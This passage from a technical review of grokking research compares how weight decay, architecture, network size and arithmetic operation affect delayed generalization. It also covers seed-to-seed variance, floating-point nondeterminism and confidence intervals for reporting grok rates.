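GELU was about four times as fast as ReLU in the wider networks on both tasks, but it was the only function that failed in every run in the narrower ones. Testing only one of these settings would have given a misleading ranking. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which they think was too strong for the narrow GELU network to fit its data. This is plausible, but the learning rate changed along with the width.

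To explain GELU's speed, they recorded the root-mean-square weight in single runs. Perceptrons with GELU and ReLU generalized at almost the same value, 0.0225 and 0.0219, after delays of 26,000 and 180,000 steps. They conclude that the activation function controls how fast the weights shrink, by a factor of about seven, but not how far they have to shrink. However, the GELU run had twice the weight decay. In another GELU run with the same decay as the ReLU run, the delay was 54,000 steps, so the activation function accounts for a factor of about three.

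They also propose that the weight size at which a network generalizes depends on its width but not on its architecture or optimizer. Their two transformer runs fit this less well, since one generalized at a typical weight size of 0.0254 with λ = 1 and the other at 0.0160 with λ = 5. This difference agrees with Truong and colleagues' finding that weights shrink further before generalization when decay is stronger.

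### Four architectures with the same settings

Verma kept the settings the same and measured where the border of memorization lies for each architecture. Besides transformers, the comparison included three other networks with four layers each:

- a perceptron with 512 units per layer
- an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each symbol to the next
- Mamba, a newer design that also reads in sequence but learns which parts of the input to keep

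These three learned addition modulo 97, with ten seeds at each of seven weight decays. The transformers learned four operations, with five seeds per operation and decay. All had 10,000 epochs. The threshold λ_c is the decay at which half of the runs generalize, according to a fitted curve. The last column converts the budget into decay times at that threshold, assuming 95,000 steps and η = 0.001:

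| Network | Runs that generalized | λ_c | 95% interval | Budget in decay times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 13 of 70 | 0.0511 | 0.0495 to 0.0591 | 4.9 |
| LSTM | 22 of 70 | 0.0365 | 0.0299 to 0.0473 | 3.5 |
| Mamba | 46 of 70 | 0.0144 | 0.0106 to 0.0159 | 1.4 |
| Transformer, 19 million parameters | 82 of 140 | 0.0128 | 0.0076 to 0.0194 | 1.2 |
| Transformer, 0.82 million parameters | 102 of 140 | 0.0077 | 0.0056 to 0.0106 | 0.7 |

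Verma's main result for transformers, a threshold of 0.0158, comes from the separate, denser sweep on addition alone. The perceptron needs about three times as much weight decay as the small transformer if that threshold is used, and nearly seven times as much if the comparison uses the figure in the table, which comes from runs of the same length.

At λ = 0.03, all ten Mamba networks generalized, but only two of the ten LSTMs and none of the perceptrons did. At λ = 0.07, every run of every architecture generalized, so an experimenter who tried only λ = 0.03 might wrongly conclude that perceptrons can't grok.

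These results are compatible with those of Manir and Rupa. Verma shows that the border between memorization and grokking lies at a different weight decay for each architecture, while Manir and Rupa show that the delays are fairly similar once each network has a suitable weight decay. In both studies, the regimes come in the same order as weight decay increases.

The order also holds in a set-up whose numerical settings are almost all different from these. Pracher and colleagues mapped 7,560 perceptrons trained with plain gradient descent on addition modulo 23, a table of only 529 entries. Their learning rates ran from 0.1 to 100 and their weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.002. However, they classified runs by final accuracy, so their "grokking" region includes networks that generalized without a delay.

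For the LSTM and Mamba, the evidence covers only the lower weight-decay border, because Verma tested no decay above 0.07. As in the earlier sweeps, longer training might lower these borders, and might lower the perceptron's most. The networks also differed in size, with 7.68 million parameters for the LSTM and 0.96 million for Mamba. Halving Mamba's size raised its threshold only from 0.0144 to 0.0163, a change within the uncertainty.

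### How large must a network be to grok?

Within one architecture, the smallest networks can generalize without memorizing first. Song and Ye tried to predict the network size at which a delay between memorization and generalization appears. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on half of the table for modular division, with λ = 1, η = 0.001 and at most 5,000 epochs. They varied the parameter count P by changing the network's width and used the ten primes from 97 to 139 as moduli.

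A network large enough to memorize its training data does not necessarily grok. Song and Ye trained these transformers on random labels and found that they can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and each label takes about 6.85 bits to specify. Memorizing all the labels therefore takes about 43,300 bits, which is the capacity of a network with about 55,000 parameters. Networks well above this size still generalized without a delay.

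Song and Ye therefore compared speeds instead of capacities. For each network size, they measured two times:

- **Generalization time.** The number of epochs until held-out accuracy on division reaches 99%.
- **Random-label time.** The number of epochs until the same kind of network fits 99% of a training set that is equally large but has random inputs and labels. No rule connects these, so the network can only memorize them.

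The network should find the rule before memorizing the data if the random-label time is longer, and should memorize first and generalize later if it is shorter. The predicted border is the size at which the two times are equal.

Both times fall as networks grow, but the random-label time falls faster. Song and Ye fitted these formulas for modulus p:

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

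random-label time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5c)

The ratio c is the number of bits in the training set divided by the number the network can store. For modulus 113, a network with 200,000 parameters has c = 0.28. The formulas predict a generalization time of about 120 epochs and a random-label time of about 210 epochs, so this network should generalize without a delay. With 400,000 parameters, the times fall to about 57 and 25 epochs, so the network should memorize first.

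Song and Ye tested the prediction by comparing the size given by the crossing points of the measured curves with the smallest network that had a delay in all ten seeds. The method ranked the ten moduli almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.988 between predicted and observed sizes. However, its predictions were typically 48% too high, so it needs a correction to give the actual size.

### A border between no delay and any delay

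Song and Ye count any positive delay as grokking, even a single epoch. At modulus 113 and widths of 62 to 66 (roughly 140,000 to 155,000 parameters), the shortest delay among the ten seeds was two or three epochs, or at most 39 steps. Even for networks with about 1.6 million parameters at modulus 139, the shortest delay was no more than 16 epochs, or about 300 steps. Under the 1,000-step cut-off used by Liu and colleagues, these runs would count as comprehension. Song and Ye's border marks where memorization starts to precede generalization by any amount, so it differs from the border between comprehension and grokking on the other maps.

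The network size at which the curves cross also depends on how they measured training accuracy. They left dropout on when measuring accuracy on the training examples but turned it off for the held-out ones. They also tallied training accuracy during each epoch, while the network was still learning from it. When they scored the random-label networks after each epoch with dropout off, the random-label time was two to fourteen times shorter, which would make the curves cross at a smaller network size.

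### Does the prediction hold at other weight decays?

Song and Ye repeated the test at seven weight decays with six moduli each, for 42 combinations in all. A combination is usable only if they could locate both the crossing and the smallest network that grokked in every seed. That was possible for 19:

| λ | Usable combinations | Predicted size ÷ observed size (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 6 | 3.8 |
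| 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.03 | 4 of 6 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | none |

The 19 predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the observed sizes. But they were too high by a factor that mostly grew as weight decay became weaker, so a correction found at one weight decay would be wrong at another. Song and Ye also found that the prediction added no detectable information beyond the modulus and the weight decay. The best support for the prediction comes from λ = 0.3, where all six moduli were usable and it ranked them correctly.

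When Song and Ye varied the training fraction, 14 of 25 combinations were usable and the rank correlation was 0.98. For the learning rate, only 6 of 25 were usable, and for depth only 2 of 25, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

The formulas predict that no network of any size will grok in every seed above a modulus of about 168, a limit that would not follow from a simple capacity argument. A larger modulus means a larger table, which takes longer to memorize, while the generalization time falls slightly. Above the limit, the curves for the two times no longer cross. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The limit is therefore approximate, which is consistent with its uncertainty interval of 149 to 193.

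Grokking returned when the networks trained on less data. At modulus 197, it reappeared in networks with about 760,000 parameters or more when they trained on 40% of the table, and in those with about 110,000 or more when they trained on 25%. Similarly, the dataset maps in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* show a shift from memorization toward comprehension as the training set grows. In both studies, whether a network memorizes first depends on its size relative to the amount of training data.

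### From 0.82 to 85 million parameters

Verma tested three much larger transformers, with 0.82 million parameters in four layers, 19 million in six and 85 million in twelve. Verma trained each size at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with ten seeds per setting, for 90 runs in all.

At λ = 1, the smallest network grokked reliably but the largest collapsed. By epoch 3,000, all of the largest network's attention heads had identical patterns, which is also how the smallest network failed at λ = 10. Size may not be the only cause, because Verma used a learning rate of 0.001 for every network, which may be too high for one with a hundred times as many parameters. Repeating the runs at a lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

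The sweep does not show a steady change in the threshold with network size. The thresholds for the small and middle networks, 0.0077 and 0.0128, have overlapping intervals, and three weight decays are too few to locate a threshold for the largest network. Verma therefore does not propose a scaling law.

The result limits how far the other size effects can be extrapolated. Larger networks generalized sooner in Kataria's sweep and in Song and Ye's, but those networks had at most about two million parameters. If the same settings can make a network forty times larger collapse, an exponent measured on small networks cannot predict how long the larger one will take to generalize.

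### Are some operations harder than others?

In 2022, Power and colleagues found that their transformers generally needed less data for operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition and multiplication, than for related operations that do not, such as subtraction and division. They suggested that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions of the two numbers. A random training set also covers a larger share of the distinct cases of a symmetric operation, because each pair has the same answer as its reverse.

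Verma compared the four basic operations modulo 97 in 280 runs, using the small and middle transformers, seven weight decays and five seeds. Models generalized in 71% to 73% of runs on addition and division, 70% on multiplication and 49% on subtraction. Symmetry doesn't explain this order, because division isn't symmetric and models did as well on it as on addition.

These rates depend heavily on the weight decays tested, which Verma chose to be close to the threshold. Across all four operations, the share of runs that generalized rose from 7 of 40 at λ = 0.003 to 40 of 40 at λ = 0.07. The low rate for subtraction therefore means that its threshold is higher, not that half of all networks cannot learn it. With only five seeds per setting, the thresholds for individual operations are too uncertain to rank.

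Manir and Rupa used multiplication modulo 97 to check whether their findings extend to a qualitatively different task. They left out all pairs containing zero, and the remaining task is much closer to addition than it looks. Modulo 5, for example, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 2 by 4 gives 8, which is 3 modulo 5, and adding the exponents gives the same result, since 2¹ × 2² = 2³. Modulo 97, the powers of 5 run through all 96 nonzero numbers in the same way, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 96.

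Because the network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, it makes no difference whether a symbol stands for a number or for its exponent. Multiplication without zero is therefore the same task as addition modulo 96, which explains why the two tasks gave similar results. The perceptron's mean delay fell from 26,800 steps on addition to 24,800 on multiplication. The transformer's fell more, from 50,800 to 35,200, but its runs varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. The experiment is good evidence that the results repeat, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

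The same relation makes Verma's result for subtraction puzzling. Apart from the 96 pairs in which zero is divided by another number, division modulo 97 is the same task as subtraction modulo 96, yet division succeeded far more often than subtraction modulo 97. This may be because 96 has many divisors while 97 is prime, so a network could learn partial patterns such as odd and even exponents, but then multiplication should have had a similar advantage over addition, and it did not. Running subtraction modulo 96 would show whether the modulus is responsible.

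Other measurements also show small differences between operations. With Mamba, Verma found a threshold of 0.0191 for multiplication, a third higher than for addition, and the two intervals do not overlap. In Song and Ye's experiments, addition and multiplication behaved alike, and the predicted network size was about 2.4 times too high for one and 2.5 times too high for the other.

Learning several operations at once takes longer. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that with weight decay λ = 0.1, transformers took about 98,000 steps to grok two tasks together and about 152,000 for three. With λ between 0.2 and 0.3, grokking took about 28,000 to 45,000 steps, and without weight decay the networks did not grok at all. Grokking thus depends on weight decay in a similar way for several tasks as for one.

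### Text classification

Outside arithmetic, researchers have usually had to induce grokking deliberately, as Liu and colleagues did for their phase diagram of handwritten digit classification. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. They trained a one-layer transformer from scratch to tell positive from negative reviews, using about 21,000 film reviews from IMDB and up to 352,000 reviews from Yelp. To delay generalization, they multiplied all the initial weights by ten and used a weak weight decay of 0.01.

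On IMDB, the network fitted nearly all of its training data within about 20,000 steps, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed near chance (50%). After about 350,000 steps, it jumped to roughly 87%.

Much of this delay probably comes from the enlarged weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the decay time is 100,000 steps, so weight decay alone would take about 230,000 steps (ln 10 ≈ 2.3 decay times) to shrink the weights to their normal initial size. The experiment shows that a text classifier can grok, but not that it would with ordinary initial weights.

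Zhu and colleagues then varied the amount of data to find what they call the critical data size, the smallest training set from which a network reaches a chosen level of held-out accuracy. This differs from the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, which is defined by comparing the efficiency of two circuits. Zhu and colleagues' measure also depends on the accuracy level chosen, and text has no obvious level because even a good classifier makes mistakes.

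For addition modulo 113, networks followed the familiar sequence. They failed to generalize from 1,000 or 1,500 examples, generalized after about 3,500 steps with around 2,000 examples, and needed only about 500 steps with plenty of data. On IMDB, the change was much more gradual. Networks with too little data still reached about 67% accuracy, well above guessing, and those with more data reached about 80%. A network can partially generalize on text by learning that some words are usually positive, so memorization is a less clear-cut regime there than in modular addition, where partial generalization is hardly possible.

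On Yelp, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. With the full dataset, the delay disappeared, even though the initial weights were still ten times too large. This agrees with the arithmetic maps, where a large enough training fraction leads to comprehension.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the width of the IMDB network from 16 to 256 and the size of the training set from 10% to 100%. Both wider and deeper networks needed more data to reach 80% accuracy. In Song and Ye's transformers, larger networks also moved from comprehension to grokking on the same training set. Neither study shows that large networks generally need more data. The IMDB networks all had the tenfold weights and the same weak weight decay, which may suit a narrow network better than a wide one.

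The large 2026 sweeps by Kataria, Verma, and Pracher and colleagues all use modular arithmetic, so they do not test whether the borders follow the same rules on text. There is some evidence that other tasks can behave differently. According to Verma, a 2026 study by Ali varied when weight decay was applied during training. The timing mattered within a critical window on tasks that require combining several learned pieces, but modular arithmetic showed no such window.

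## Random seeds and numerical noise

Many of the comparisons so far rest on three to ten runs per setting, and some of the largest maps have a single run per cell. The reliability of these results depends on how much runs differ when only the random seed changes. In at least one network, even two runs with the same seed can end differently because of rounding errors.

### What a seed changes

A seed can change the data split, the initial weights, the batch order, or some combination of these, depending on the experiment. Kataria used the whole training set at every step, so the repeated runs had no batch order to vary and differed in their initial weights. Ootani's very small transformer always started from the same pretrained weights, so a seed changed only the data split and the batch order. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) averages its results for a 48-layer transformer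 over five seeds that all share one data split.

### How much the grokking time varies

Kataria reran ten settings with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean. The paper gives a maximum of 18%, for a setting near the boundary (λ = 0.1, η = 0.001), but that combination isn't among the ten settings it lists. One listed setting (f = 0.97, λ = 3) varied by 68%. Four of its networks generalized after 350 steps on average, and the fifth did not generalize.

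For fast settings, these figures also depend on how often Kataria measured accuracy. At one setting, all five grokking times are 300 steps. At another, the mean is 420 steps and the standard deviation 45, which four runs at 400 steps and one at 500 would give. Kataria apparently measured accuracy every 100 steps, too rarely to detect small differences between fast runs. This hardly matters for slow settings, such as division with f = 0.3, where the mean was 11,060 steps and the standard deviation was 14% of the mean.

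Other networks varied more. Ootani trained networks from ten seeds on addition modulo 10 at λ = 0.1. They generalized between about epoch 320 and epoch 760, so the slowest took 2.4 times as long as the fastest. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports that the fitted rate at which the weights shrank varied by 32% across 13 seeds in one transformer setting. Leaving out the ends of the fitted period changed that rate by less than 2%, so most of the scatter came from the seeds. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found much less variation between seeds on modular addition than on a task based on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet.

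### When chance decides the regime

Variation of 8% changes the colour of a cell only if the grokking time is close to the training budget. Suppose that times at every setting follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean, and that the budget is 150,000 steps:

| Mean grokking time | Runs that generalize within the budget |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | practically all |
| 140,000 | 81% |
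| 150,000 | 50% |
| 160,000 | 22% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% |

If the grokking time is proportional to 1/λ, the grok rate should rise from 10% to 90% when λ increases by about 23%. Verma's results would fit such a narrow band, since three of ten perceptrons generalized at λ = 0.05 and all ten did at 0.07.

Scatter in timing cannot explain every failure, though. Verma's transformers had grok rates of roughly 90% to 100% between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, a range at least six times above the threshold, so a few networks failed far from the border. In Ootani's experiments at λ = 0.1, networks typically generalized in the first half of the 1,500 epochs, yet 14 of 100 seeds failed in a larger test on the same task. These failures look more like a separate group than the slow end of a single distribution.

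Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) saw two such groups in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which did not study grokking. They trained transformers of various sizes to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group with high accuracy and a group with low accuracy. The share in the successful group mostly rose gradually with size, while the results for a single seed could jump from one group to the other. An average can be misleading when results split this way. If half of the networks reach 100% and half stay at 10%, the mean is 55%, but no network has an accuracy near that.

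### How rounding can change a run

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in the 32-bit format that many of these experiments use. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

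Training a network involves many sums, and programs speed them up by splitting each one into parts and combining the partial results. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the total then depends on the order in which the program combines them. That order can change with the number of processor threads (parallel streams of work), and it differs between types of graphics processor (GPU). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that software settings can force repeatable results on one type of GPU but not across types.

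Tiny numerical differences can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows. The resulting models varied about as much as models trained with different sources of randomness. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly for changes made later.

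### The same seed on different hardware

Ootani tested whether rounding alone can decide if a network generalizes. The task was again addition modulo 10, with the same 70% threshold for success. The two runs in each pair used the same seeds, so their data split, batch order and initial weights were identical.

The first test compared one, four and sixteen processor threads at λ = 0.01, using 300 seeds. Four and sixteen threads gave identical results for every seed. In a direct check on one seed, even the final weights matched to the last bit. The useful comparison was therefore between one thread and four. The second test compared a CPU with a GPU at λ = 0.1, using 100 seeds. Ootani turned off a GPU feature that shortens numbers to save time, so both devices worked at full 32-bit precision. These are the outcomes, worked out from the published totals:

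| Outcome for the same seed | One thread and four threads | CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized both times | 53 | 76 |
| Generalized only with one thread, or only on the CPU | 21 | 10 |
| Generalized only with four threads, or only on the GPU | 28 | 9 |
| Never generalized | 198 | 5 |
| Seeds whose outcome flipped | 49 of 300 | 19 of 100 |

Going from one thread to four lowered best held-out accuracy from 80% to zero with seed 57 and raised it from 25% to 100% with seed 132. The average change was 17 percentage points. The overall grok rates barely changed, going from 74 to 81 of 300 networks in the thread test and from 86 to 85 of 100 in the device test.

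To check for a systematic effect, Ootani used McNemar's test, which counts only the seeds whose outcome flipped. If the number of threads does not favour either outcome, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would then occur 39% of the time with 49 flips, so the thread test gives no evidence of a systematic effect (p = 0.39). In the device test, the flips split 10 to 9, the most even split possible with 19 flips, so p = 1.

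A small effect could still exist. In the thread test, the 95% interval for the change in grok rate with one thread runs from 6.9 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher. The grok rate is about 25%, so a seven-point difference would be more than a quarter of it. For the devices, the interval extends about nine points in either direction.

If the seed had no influence, about 115 of the 300 outcomes would have differed between one thread and four. Only 49 did, so the data split and batch order clearly mattered. In the device test, 19 of 100 seeds gave different outcomes on the CPU and GPU, not far below the 25 or so expected from unrelated runs. Networks that generalized on the CPU also did so on the GPU 88% of the time, hardly more than the overall rate of 85%, so at that setting a seed's success on one device was little guide to its success on the other.

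The threshold also causes some of the flips. There are only 20 held-out sums, so 70% means 14 correct answers, and a single answer can change the outcome. With thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, the number of flips ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread test and from 8 to 23 in the device test. Neither test showed a systematic effect at any of these thresholds.

These results all come from one very small model, one CPU library and one GPU. Ootani leaves open whether the effect persists in larger networks, where rounding errors might average out. The thread test also can't distinguish a network that never generalizes from one that would have generalized soon after training stopped, and its runs lasted only about a fifth of a decay time. Much longer runs would show how many flips were just delays.

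### Conclusions that did not survive

Ootani describes three conclusions that looked convincing until further runs contradicted them:

- **More threads prevent grokking.** A change in the thread count seemed to lower the result from 95% to 55%. Over 300 seeds, there was no detectable difference.
- **GPUs suppress grokking.** One comparison gave 45% on the GPU and 95% on the CPU. Over 100 seeds, the rates were 85% and 86%.
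- **The network cannot learn a harder task.** None of ten networks learned (a·b + c·d) mod 10 from about 8% of the inputs.

Ootani calls the percentages in the first two cases grok rates, but also describes each case as a story based on one seed, and a grok rate requires several seeds. The percentages are probably held-out accuracies, since 19, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 20 give exactly 95%, 55% and 45%.

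Ootani attributes all three mistakes to seeds, but the third result already came from ten seeds. More seeds at the same setting would probably have confirmed the failure. Using more training data or stronger weight decay overturned it. Repeated runs show only how reliable a result is at the setting tested.

Training only a few networks caused a milder error in the same study. On the related task (a + b)·(c + d) mod 10 with 20% of the inputs, none of the first three networks grokked, but three of ten did in a later experiment. If the true grok rate is 30%, three runs will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

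### What ten runs can show

A grok rate from a few runs is an estimate of the rate that a very large number of runs would give. One standard way to express its uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Verma also uses. It contains every true rate p that satisfies

|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where k of n runs generalized. The square root is the standard deviation of the observed rate if the true rate is p, and the factor 1.96 gives an interval with about 95% confidence. For five successes in ten runs, the condition holds for p between 0.24 and 0.76. A cell with this result could belong to a setting where three quarters of all networks fail, or to one where three quarters succeed.

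| Runs that generalized | Compatible true grok rates |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 15 of 30 | 33% to 67% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, usually gives slightly wider intervals. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses it to qualify its statements about "100% of runs", giving 69.2% to 100% for ten successes out of ten and 78.1% to 99.2% for 28 out of 30.

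Ootani's published success rates for the same task at λ = 0.1 are 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 86 of 100. All three are compatible with a true rate of 86%, at which there is a 22% chance that all ten runs succeed. Ootani therefore treats differences below about 30 percentage points as noise when each rate comes from ten seeds.

Ten runs are enough to detect large differences. The confidence intervals for Verma's perceptrons are 11% to 60% at weight decay λ = 0.05 and 72% to 100% at λ = 0.07, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

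### Reading a jagged border

With one run per cell, as in Kataria's main sweep, a cell whose true grok rate is 50% is as likely to be coloured as grokking as not. A ragged border or an isolated cell of the wrong colour may therefore show only that the grok rate there is neither 0% nor 100%.

A clean border does not guarantee a sharp change either. Suppose the true success rates in five neighbouring cells are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each cell gets one independent run. In 59% of such rows, all the failures come before all the successes, so the map shows a clean border even though the rate rises gradually. Using the same seed throughout, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* does, can make the border even smoother, because neighbouring runs then share the same randomness.

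A jagged border can also be a real property of training. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the border between settings where training is stable and settings where it diverges. The border kept showing new detail as he zoomed in by more than ten orders of magnitude. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extended this work to transformers, the fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. On a grokking map, this would apply to the edge of the confusion phase at high learning rates, where training diverges, but it does not show that the border between memorization and grokking is fractal.

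Rerunning a map with the same seed on the same machine can't show whether a jagged edge comes from the settings or from the particular run, because the same edge could reappear in either case. Rerunning it with different seeds can, as in the 2023 consistency check by Shabalin and colleagues. A notch comes from the settings if it stays in place across seeds, and from the particular run if it moves.

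### Reporting grok rates

Running ten seeds for every cell of a 16 × 16 map takes 2,560 runs. An experimenter could use fewer by starting with one run per cell and adding nine more only near the borders. If 40 cells are near a border, that takes 616 runs. A few cells far from any border also need repeats, because some failures occur there too. The map should then show the grok rate of each repeated cell with an interval, or at least the number of runs behind it.

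The repeats should include several data splits, especially near the critical training fraction. Some splits there may lack information that no choice of initial weights can make up for, as in the toy model of Liu and colleagues. Training two networks with different initial weights on each of five splits would help show whether the split or the initial weights matter more. If the two networks on each split usually agree but results differ between splits, the choice of training data is the main cause of the variation.

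Using the same seeds for both conditions in a comparison removes some of the scatter, as in Ootani's tests. The processor type, thread count and software versions also belong in the report, because the seed alone doesn't guarantee the same run on another machine.

A grok rate also needs a stated training budget and a rule for counting networks that generalize and later stop generalizing. Ootani judges each run by its best held-out accuracy, so such a network counts as a success, though it would count as a failure on a map based on final accuracy.

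Runs that never generalize should stay in the results. Pracher and colleagues analyse timing in their transformer sweep using only the runs that eventually grokked, which is reasonable for describing those runs but doesn't show how often runs failed. In Kataria's setting with the 68% variation, counting the failed run at the full budget of 150,000 steps would raise the mean from 350 to 30,280, which is still a lower bound. The median of all five runs would remain a few hundred steps, so reporting the median with "4 of 5 generalized" describes this setting better than either mean.
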